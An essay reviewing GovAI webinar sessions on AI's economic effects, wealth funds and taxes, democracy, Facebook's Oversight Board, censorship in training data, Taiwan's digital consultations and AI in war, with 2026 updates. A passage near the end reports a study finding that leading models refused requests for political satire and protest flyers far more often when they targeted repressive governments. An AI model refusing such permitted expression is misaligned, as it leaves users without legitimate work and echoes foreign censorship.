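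Rachael Ngai of the London School of Economics doubted that AI would solve the problem soon. Improving it was taking more and more human researchers, and she questioned whether it could match human intuition and imagination. She gave the example of video recognition software, which easily identified Zumba dancing but was right less than 10% of the time about people drinking coffee. She did not think child benefits and maternity leave would raise birth rates enough either. Women did three hours of housework and childcare for every hour that men did, so she put more hope in paid services that replace housework and in changing norms about mothers.

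Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, took explosive growth more seriously. Growth had been far slower before the Industrial Revolution, and slower still before farming. Another jump of the same size, about twentyfold, would mean growth of 40% a year. He mentioned a survey of economists and environmental scientists about when growth would end. About half of those with an opinion said this century and half said never, and apparently nobody said growth might speed up. *Economic growth under transformative AI*, by Trammell and Korinek, describes models with outcomes ranging from shrinking economies to Type II explosions.

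Trammell also asked what anyone could do with this knowledge. A philanthropist who foresaw electricity decades ahead might have had no way to use that foresight. He thought the empty planet scenario was different, because action now could permanently change which path humanity takes. He joked that destroying ideas would also work, since it would leave less knowledge per person, but seriously suggested that a little extra research or fertility might be enough to keep progress going until AI could sustain it. Chad Jones agreed that the most interesting question was whether AI would arrive soon enough.

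### Weak links in 2026

That race looks much less close now. Population decline takes generations to have much effect, while AI has already done a small piece of the kind of research that Ngai doubted machines could do. In his copy of the chapter with Aghion, Chad Jones notes an error in a proof about growth explosions that need only partial automation. He credits Trammell with a correct version and links to another, by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which he calls elegant.

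The debate is now about how fast growth would accelerate. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but he thinks "weak links" will delay the large gains. People have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute. In his slides, Jones recalls Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, saying in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans.

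Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on the idea. If machines did a share s of the economy's work in unlimited quantities, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Their preferred value for σ is 0.3. The formula gives very different answers at other values:

| Work done without limit by machines | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
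|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | +1% | +2% | +6% |
| Cognitive work (a third of GDP) | +19% | +50% | 3.4 times |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti also simulated future growth. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their present trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. This happens even though they assume that ideas get steeply harder to find, because automation makes the economy larger, which allows more resources to go into research. The difficulty of finding new ideas, which Ben Jones illustrated with a fishing pond, is therefore less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2020, provided that machines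 also take over the production of goods.

In *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), the managing editor of the journal that published Chad Jones's essay concluded from it that AI's effect on growth would be modest for a while. The essay also made him wonder whether gains in health might matter more than gains in GDP. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts much faster growth, at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation to come sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between the two camps to how seriously they take bottlenecks.

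The slow scenario is hard to accept as a best guess. It bases its pace on 1950–2023, and for nearly all of that time no machine could write a program or a proof from a plain description. To measure that history, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks had been automated and when. Still, the logic of weak links is sound, and the important question is how many tasks will still need people, and for how long.

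### Altman's forecast and Gale's haircut

The same dispute came up at GovAI's 2022 session with Altman. Altman predicted that the cost of intelligence, meaning what people pay for a task that takes a lot of thought, would halve every two years or even every 18 months. Korinek compared this to an economy that doubles every two years, growing about 41% a year.

Gale replied with Baumol's point that productivity grows slowly in some services. A haircut takes as long as it did 300 years ago, and health care and education also depend on human contact. He suggested that Altman could claim victory if productivity doubled every four years in half the economy. He also worried about change happening too fast. If driverless cars replaced all drivers overnight, the disruption would be severe, but if it took many years, drivers could move to other jobs.

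Halving the cost of thinking doubles the economy only if thinking makes up nearly all of the cost of everything. In "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman tries to address the other costs with robots that build houses and other robots that build those robots. But his example leaves out the cost of land, which AI cannot make more of, because the owner of the house already has the land.

Altman did not think that simply scaling up large language models was the most likely path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he would not predict when it would arrive. He expected progress from models that handle different kinds of data, work over long periods, choose what to learn from and pursue complicated goals. Today's AI agents do much of this with a language model at their core. His remark was a fair forecast that new methods would be needed, rather than an expression of scepticism about language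 models.

### The American Equity Fund

Altman wanted to "make everybody an owner". He said about half of Americans own no shares or land, and he distrusted institutions that decide what people need. According to a reader's notes in Scrapbox's *Moore's Law for Everything*, his essay proposes two annual taxes. Companies above a certain size would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their private land in dollars. An American Equity Fund would distribute the shares and money to citizens.

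The notes put the value of US companies at about $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion. Taxing both at 2.5% would raise $2 trillion a year, or roughly $8,000 for each American adult. The blog semiautomaticwaffle (2025) gives Altman's figure as $13,500 within a decade, so the plan relied on rapid growth in asset values. The tax would also transfer a lot of ownership. If companies paid it by issuing new shares, the original shareholders would own about 78% of each company after ten years.

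Gale loved the spirit of the plan but worried that it would be hard to administer. If the government taxed only companies and land, he argued, people would move their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Taxing those as well would mean valuing every person's unsold assets every year. Altman replied that this was why he had chosen to tax companies, which have a share price, rather than individuals. He was willing to leave yachts untaxed because their value does not compound. Using share prices is a good answer for listed companies, but it does not help with private ones, which have no daily price.

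A viewer asked how the tax would stop companies from moving abroad. Altman said he would base it on the share of revenue they earned in America. He hoped all countries would eventually agree on one rate, but admitted this was probably unrealistic. Gale thought the problem was solvable, since the US already taxes foreign companies on their American income.

Ben Garfinkel asked why the government should hand out shares and not cash. Gale saw little difference at first, but thought people would be more likely to save shares than cash and so build up wealth over 10 or 20 years. Altman gave a political reason, saying that people given $3,000 resent Jeff Bezos when Amazon's share price rises, while people given an Amazon share celebrate. When a viewer asked whether shared ownership was better than the citizen decision-making that Tang and Landemore favour, Altman said both were needed.

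### Robot taxes and basic income

Gale firmly rejected Bill Gates's proposal to tax robots. He said he did not know what counted as a robot, since by some definitions a washing machine or Microsoft Windows would be one. He also argued that it made little sense to tax machines while governments subsidise investment in them.

Stiglitz had been more sympathetic to taxing robots in GovAI's *Joseph Stiglitz & Anton Korinek on AI and Inequality*. He argued that a firm that replaces a worker leaves society to pay for the unemployment, just as a coal plant's owner does not pay for climate damage unless there is a carbon tax. He left open how high a robot tax should be. His argument is a good reason to make firms bear some of the cost of dismissals, but it does not answer Gale's objection, because a government can do that without defining a robot.

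They also disagreed about UBI. Stiglitz opposed introducing it in the next 30–40 years because he thought moving to clean energy, repairing infrastructure and improving education would take enormous amounts of labour. Korinek asked whether faster progress in AI would change his mind, and Stiglitz said that, barring miracles, it would not. But if machines can do this work, such as building wind farms, more cheaply than people can, it will not keep people employed.

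Gale favoured a UBI even without AI, as an addition to existing benefits. He said studies suggested that people would work only slightly less. He also favoured large wage subsidies to draw people into jobs, so that a worker on $10 an hour might get another $20 from the government. The economist Daniel Susskind worried that payments without work would weaken the sense that everyone contributes. Altman agreed that income was only half of the solution. He hoped people would find purpose in making things for one another and in helping to decide which values AI should have.

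Gale suggested paying for a UBI with a value-added tax, and said the combination could be more progressive than the income tax. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, which Gale reviewed, Korinek and Lockwood also support taxing consumption during the period when people's work loses value but people still do most of the consumption. A 25% consumption tax is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth. A robot tax during this period would discourage useful investment.

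Korinek and Lockwood's advice changes if AI systems come to own and use most of the economy's resources themselves. A consumption tax would then miss most of the economy, and governments would have to tax AI capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best rate is around 4% of the capital's value a year, higher than Altman's 2.5%. So Gale may be right about robot taxes now but wrong later. Korinek and Lockwood do not settle his dispute with Stiglitz, because they study taxes meant to raise money, not taxes meant to steer innovation.

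### From a compulsory tax to donated shares

The most radical proposal in OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper was a national public wealth fund, partly financed by AI companies, that would invest across the AI economy and pay returns to citizens (Fortune, 2026). By June the plan involved donated shares. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) reported that some industry sources expected a stake of 1% to 5%, and that the government would probably need permission from Congress to hold it.

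Donations avoid most of the problems Gale raised, since nobody has to value assets every year or chase companies abroad, but they also give up most of the money. Altman's 2021 plan would have taken 2.5% of every large company each year, whether or not the company agreed.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a compulsory fund instead, and Fortune reported that he wanted it to pay each person $1,000 a year. That would cost about $340 billion annually, so a fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need $8.5 trillion. For a 5% stake to be worth that much, the companies would have to be worth $170 trillion, more than three times the value Altman's essay gave for all US companies. A voluntary fund of the size under discussion might make people feel like owners, but it could not replace their wages.

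### Poorer countries

None of these funds would pay anyone outside the United States. Stiglitz thought AI could end a 50-year period of catching up by many poorer countries, above all China and India. They had caught up largely by exporting manufactured goods, and manufacturing jobs were now declining worldwide. AI would also reduce the value of unskilled labour and of many natural resources, the main things poor countries have to sell. A government can tax the winners and compensate the losers within its own country, but almost no such system exists between countries. Stiglitz said that trade and tax agreements already favoured the rich.

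Altman's first instinct, offered with low confidence, was that low-wage countries would benefit most because AI would make so many things cheaper. Gale expected resources to flow towards the United States and Europe if they led in AI, with the gap widening over time.

Both effects could occur together. A village clinic might get excellent medical advice for almost nothing while the local garment factory loses its customers to competitors that use robots. But people need income to buy even cheap goods, and a country that loses its exports has less to spend on imports, so Stiglitz's fear is more convincing than Altman's hope, at least for countries whose exports depend on cheap labour. Altman himself said that redistribution would eventually need a global solution, though he felt strange telling other countries what to do.

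## What did the sessions say about democracy, censorship and war?

Every plan for sharing the gains from AI needs a government willing to carry it out. In June 2020 Carles Boix, a political scientist at Princeton, asked whether technology was undermining democracy, the kind of government most likely to do so. Later sessions covered who should decide what people may say on Facebook, how censorship gets into AI systems, and how citizens can help write the rules for new technology. The last of the five political sessions, in April 2022, was about war.

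### From Manchester to Silicon Valley

In GovAI's *Carles Boix and Sir Tim Besley on Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads*, Boix summarised his 2019 book, which starts from nineteenth-century doubts that democracy and capitalism could coexist. Marx thought they were incompatible, because people with votes would not leave the property of the rich alone. John Stuart Mill thought they could coexist only if the population was highly educated. Yet after the Second World War they coexisted well in rich countries for decades. Boix attributed both that success and the trouble since to the kind of worker that each period's technology made valuable.

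| Production model | Technology | Workers in demand | Income inequality | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester, 19th century | Mechanised textile mills | Unskilled workers, in place of artisans | High | Few people could vote |
| Detroit, 20th century | Electricity, interchangeable parts, the assembly line | Semi-skilled workers | Falling | Moderate parties competing for the median voter |
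| Silicon Valley, since the 1970s | Cheap computing | Highly skilled workers | Rising | Distrust, abstention and polarisation |

In the third model, computers take over routine jobs in the middle of the pay scale, much as Autor described in his January 2021 session. Boix added that cheap computing helped bring China and other East Asian countries into the world economy, with important effects on wages in Europe and North America.

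In the mid-1960s, about 60% of Americans thought politicians cared what people like them thought. By the time of Boix's talk, 20% did. In Britain, the figure was 10% in 2014. Voter abstention in Western Europe rose from about 15% in the early 1970s to about 33%, and was highest among the young and the poor.

Boix found it puzzling that mainstream parties did so little in response. The platforms of the centre-left and centre-right converged until the late 1980s and then stayed close. He thought globalisation and the cost of pensions might have limited what the parties could do, but he also pointed to their incentives. Their share of the whole electorate has fallen since the 1970s, from about 70% to 45% today, but their share of the votes cast held at around 80% until the financial crisis of 2007–08.

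These figures are fairly consistent with each other. When 15% of people abstain, 80% of the vote is 68% of the electorate, and when 33% abstain, it is 54%. Abstention therefore accounts for more than half of the decline, and the parties lost no seats to it as long as their supporters abstained at the same rate as everyone else. They began losing seats only when people voted for someone else.

The new parties competed over trade and immigration. Post-war parties had argued mainly about taxes and benefits, because industrial workers in rich countries did not yet face competition from poor countries. Once they did, many working-class voters turned against both trade and immigration, while the middle class split. In the countries Boix showed, people in the poorest fifth were two or three times as likely as those in the richest fifth to vote for populist parties. He disliked the word "populist"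 and preferred "nationalist" or "anti-globalisation".

Trust in politicians rose in Finland, to about 40%, although Finns had the same computers and the same Chinese competition as everyone else. Technology therefore cannot explain the loss of trust elsewhere by itself. Boix suspected that small countries cope better because representatives are closer to their voters, but he said he was not sure.

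He was fairly optimistic that rich democracies would survive. Over the past 200 years, a poor democracy has had about a 6% chance of breaking down each year, enough for half of them to fail within 11 years. For very rich democracies, the chance has been close to zero. American income per person rose from about $2,500 in 1870 to about $30,000, in 1990 dollars, so there is far more money to compensate people who lose their jobs. Democratic breakdowns had not become more common as of 2015, when his data ended.

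But this record is less reassuring if, as Boix thought, economic development protected democracy largely by making incomes more equal. It would then be a poor guide to what happens when rich countries become much less equal, which he feared AI might cause. He replied that people accept inequality they consider fair. In laboratory experiments, they usually split money equally but accept unequal shares when some participants have put in more effort. That may not help much if most income comes from owning machines, since such income would have little to do with effort.

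Boix wanted limits on the political power of money, higher turnout among poor and young people, and the break-up of some large companies. He showed a chart of published forecasts of when AI would replace human work, which ran from 2020 to the end of the century, and did not claim to know the answer himself. GovAI's transcript ends with his talk, so the response by Tim Besley, an economist at the London School of Economics, is only in the recording.

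### A supreme court for Facebook

Noah Feldman, a constitutional lawyer at Harvard, proposed a less drastic way to restrain a large technology company, which was to give it a court. In GovAI's webinar *The Design of Facebook's Oversight Board*, he said that democracies have relied heavily on constitutional courts for the past 50 or 60 years to settle disputes about what speech to allow, and he saw no reason why a company could not do the same. When he had the idea, he had just written a biography of James Madison, the chief designer of the US Constitution, and had worked on new constitutions in Iraq and Tunisia. Facebook's leaders liked the idea and announced the Oversight Board in September 2019.

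When Feldman spoke a year later, the Board had 20 members and was about to start work. Facebook could not simply dismiss them, because their three-year terms renewed automatically. Facebook had put money into a trust, which then became independent and paid the members. The Board would apply Facebook's content rules and a short list of values the company had adopted, such as safety, dignity and free expression. It had to publish the reasons for its decisions, and it would consider international law without being bound by it.

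Feldman gave two explanations for why Facebook agreed, one public-spirited and one cynical, and accepted both. The first was that Mark Zuckerberg should not personally decide whether a post by the US president stays up, as Zuckerberg was the first to say. The second was that Facebook expected to gain from the arrangement. Feldman said that company managers have a legal duty to their shareholders, and that he knew of no one in history who had given up power without expecting to benefit.

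He also argued that a sham would not work, because companies now face so much scrutiny that they must actually be independent to be trusted. He admitted that this was an empirical claim and could be wrong.

In an early and prominent test, the Oversight Board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump over his posts during the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The Board upheld the suspension but called an indefinite penalty without standards inappropriate, according to The Stanford Daily's *Experts talk Facebook Oversight Board, Trump suspension in Stanford Cyber Policy Center*.

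Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, count more than 200 Board decisions, which bind Meta (formerly Facebook) to leave a post up or take it down. That is about 35 a year for platforms with billions of users. Most of the Board's influence must therefore come from its policy recommendations, which Meta is free to reject. By the Board's count, Meta has adopted about three quarters of its more than 300 recommendations "either whole or in part". Yoshino and Lemos are Board members, and the phrase could cover some very partial adoptions. But Chu (2026), in *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance*, also finds that the Board has made Meta more transparent and influenced its policies. Chu compares the Board with the European Union's system, in which certified outside bodies settle disputes between users and platforms.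 EU law provides for these appeals, so they do not depend on a company's goodwill.

Feldman did not think a court like the Board was the only possible model for AI. He had learned what to avoid from Google's AI ethics committee, which collapsed almost immediately after critics attacked its membership. One alternative he raised was the institutional review board, a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. His discussants had studied other options. Gillian Hadfield had proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and companies choose among them, and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer had worked on the idea of an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics centre near Geneva.

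Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up independent bodies with irrevocable funding, published decisions, and members the company can remove only for cause. They judge Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has appointed a majority of the company's directors, by this standard. They call the trust innovative but object that its governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve for only a year, and shareholders can sometimes override it.

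These are sensible conditions for independence, but they don't address timing. The Board reviews decisions Meta has already made, which works well enough for a post that Meta can restore, but no company can recall a model once people have downloaded it. For the most dangerous systems, Feldman's review board is a better starting point than his court because it decides before anyone can be harmed.

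### Censorship in the training data

In October 2020 Margaret Roberts described research with Eddie Yang on how censorship affects AI that isn't designed to deal with politics. They studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of perhaps 300 numbers. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar lists. Companies and academics publish ready-made embeddings that developers build into their own software. A program that sorts news headlines can then treat Boston and Seattle as similar before it has processed any headlines.

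Many developers who work in Chinese train their models on one of two online encyclopedias. China blocks the Chinese-language Wikipedia but does not control what people write in it. Baidu Baike is available in China, but it censors entries before publication, and anyone who tries to create one on the protests of June 1989 gets a message saying they can't. It also has 16 times as many pages, partly because the block drove contributors away from Wikipedia. Its size makes it attractive to developers who only want more data.

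Yang and Roberts took embeddings that other researchers had trained in the same way on each encyclopedia. They drew up lists of about 100 words for each topic, such as democracy or surveillance, and measured how close each word was to positive and negative adjectives. For a word x, the score is

average similarity of x to positive words − average similarity of x to negative words.

If "election" scored 0.02 in Baidu Baike and 0.10 in Wikipedia, the difference of −0.08 would mean that the word appears in less favorable contexts in Baidu Baike. To test whether such differences could be due to chance, Yang and Roberts repeatedly shuffled the encyclopedia labels on the lists of numbers and compared the resulting differences with the real one.

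Freedom, democracy, elections and collective action had more negative associations in Baidu Baike, and surveillance, social control and the Communist Party had more positive ones. To test whether Baidu Baike simply reflected what people in mainland China think, Yang and Roberts asked about 1,000 of them which of two descriptions, one taken from each encyclopedia, suited a word better. Neither encyclopedia was consistently closer to their answers.

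They then trained three kinds of program to label headlines as positive or negative, changing only the embeddings. Overall accuracy was about the same, but the errors differed. With Baidu Baike's embeddings, the programs were more likely to label headlines about democracy negative. In one headline from GovAI's transcript, Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. The program using Wikipedia's embeddings labelled it positive, and the one using Baidu Baike's labelled it negative. A human reader agreed with the Baidu Baike version that another headline, about who was "shamed" by democratisation in Bhutan, was negative. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would see no reason to prefer either encyclopedia, and might choose the larger one.

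Ding, who studied Chinese AI at GovAI, asked whether "democracy" was a good test, since the Communist Party ranks it second among its 12 core values. Roberts said this was one reason for using 100 related words. Ding also asked why events that censors had erased should look negative rather than neutral. Roberts agreed that the results for disfavoured events and people were less decisive, probably because Baidu Baike had so little about them.

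This could hurt the censors too. Software trained on text that omits forbidden topics may be bad at recognising them, and a government that uses it to monitor public opinion may misread its citizens. Roberts had not yet tested the effect on censorship software.

Ding and Dafoe both pointed out that the two encyclopedias differ in more than censorship, including in who edits them. As a cleaner experiment, they suggested training one model on all posts from a Chinese social network and another on only the posts that censors left up. Roberts liked the idea but noted that it would miss what people were too afraid to write. Dafoe also imagined a subtler form of censorship, in which software suggests approved synonyms as people type. Today's language models would make this easy to build.

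Ding's last question was whether the finding, which concerned embeddings, would also hold for large language models like GPT-3. Roberts expected the original training data to matter even more in those models. The best recent evidence comes from the Oversight Board, which Feldman designed. Suzor's *An Export We Don't Want* describes how Board members asked ten leading models from six companies for satirical poems and protest flyers about governments and their leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which punish such criticism, but only 14% of those about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Board queried the models from Australia, mostly through servers in the United States, so the refusals can affect people who don't live under those countries' laws.

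Suzor says the Board does not know why this happens. Possible causes include biased training data and safety training that teaches models to avoid legal trouble. The Board's other results point towards safety training. When models gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments. They also tended to advise against protesting in the repressive countries, but the reason they gave was usually the danger, not the merits of the regime. A model that had absorbed propaganda in the way Roberts described should have given answers more favourable to those governments. Comparing the same models before and after safety training would be a better test.

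### Taiwan's online consultations

Roberts had shown how a state can distort what software learns from the public, while Audrey Tang was trying to use software to help a state listen to its citizens. Tang was a member of g0v, a Taiwanese community of volunteer programmers, and joined the government after the student-led Sunflower Movement protests of 2014. GovAI published a recording and a short summary of the March 2021 session with Tang and Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, but no transcript.

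GovAI's summary, *Audrey Tang and Hélène Landemore on Taiwan's Digital Democracy*, deals mostly with vTaiwan. In this process, officials, companies and citizens first collect facts about an issue and then debate it using a program called pol.is. People vote on short statements and can add their own, but they cannot reply to one another, which removes most of the reward for being rude. The software groups people who vote alike and picks out statements that win support across the groups. GovAI called this an example of "structured transparency", its term for making information useful without making it easy to misuse.

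By 2021 vTaiwan had covered more than 30 issues. The best-known was Uber, whose drivers were competing with licensed taxis. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang recalled working on the issue before becoming a minister in 2016. The government afterwards let people hail taxis by app but required professional licences and insurance. The method suited this issue because most people on either side could agree that passengers should be safe, and it would be harder to use on an issue where one side has to lose.

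vTaiwan also hears only from people who choose to take part. A discussion on SayIt, an online archive of Tang's conversations, contrasts its focus on stakeholders, the people with a direct interest in an issue, with a "mini-public", a small group that organisers usually choose at random to resemble the whole population. Landemore favours the second approach. Her book *Open Democracy*, which How to Citizen recommends to listeners of its interview with Tang, argues that elections tend to fill parliaments with unusually wealthy and confident people. Assemblies chosen by lot would look more like the country, and she thinks their variety of experience would help them make better decisions.

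Tang has since combined the two ideas. In 2023 they helped launch Alignment Assemblies, online forums where, according to TIME, ordinary people discuss the uses, ethics and regulation of AI. Tang described contacting hundreds of thousands of people for a consultation on how far the state should control online platforms, then selecting a representative 450 to deliberate online one Saturday.

Tang also argues that assemblies chosen by lot save time, because inviting 1,000 people produces much the same conclusions as inviting 100,000. Sampling theory partly supports this. If 450 people are a true random sample, the share who hold a given view will usually be within about five percentage points of the whole population's, and adding thousands more people improves this only a little. But those who answer a message and give up their Saturday are not a random sample, even if the organisers balance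 them by age and region. Tang concedes that nearly everyone is left out, so people may not accept the result as their own.

These projects have shown that hundreds of strangers can discuss technical rules online in an orderly way, but that doesn't mean anyone will act on their conclusions. Taiwan's government could turn an agreement about taxis into law because it had authority over taxis, but it has no such authority over the American companies that build the leading AI models. So although Altman told GovAI that citizens should help decide AI's values, his own company would have to choose to let them.

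### AI and war

The session on war took place on 4 April 2022, less than six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Robert Trager of GovAI hosted Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, and Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. GovAI's *Paul Scharre & Helen Toner on AI Capabilities and the Nature of Warfare* (2022) has a recording and a three-sentence notice, but no transcript or summary of their arguments.

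Toner and Scharre had discussed the subject in public before, at a March 2021 panel held by CNAS, the Washington think tank where Scharre works (CNAS, 2021). Scharre moderated and Toner spoke. The panel covered confidence-building measures, which are steps rivals take to avoid starting a war by accident, such as exchanging information or agreeing on rules of conduct.

Scharre, who had led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, set out his later view in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025. He expected AI to take on more of the thinking in war until, perhaps after several decades, fighting moved as fast as people can react, or faster. He feared that commanders would lose the ability to control escalation, and that nobody knows how to end a war fought faster than people can follow.

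The first part of that forecast was already coming true. In 2026 the policy analyst Dean Ball told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that Anthropic and the Pentagon had signed a contract in June 2024 to use Claude in classified work, including intelligence analysis and active combat operations. This does not mean that battles now move too fast for human commanders, and a model that summarises intelligence may even give them more time to think. The dispute that followed was about control and had little to do with speed. The contract restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon would not accept such limits from a supplier. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the decision in court.
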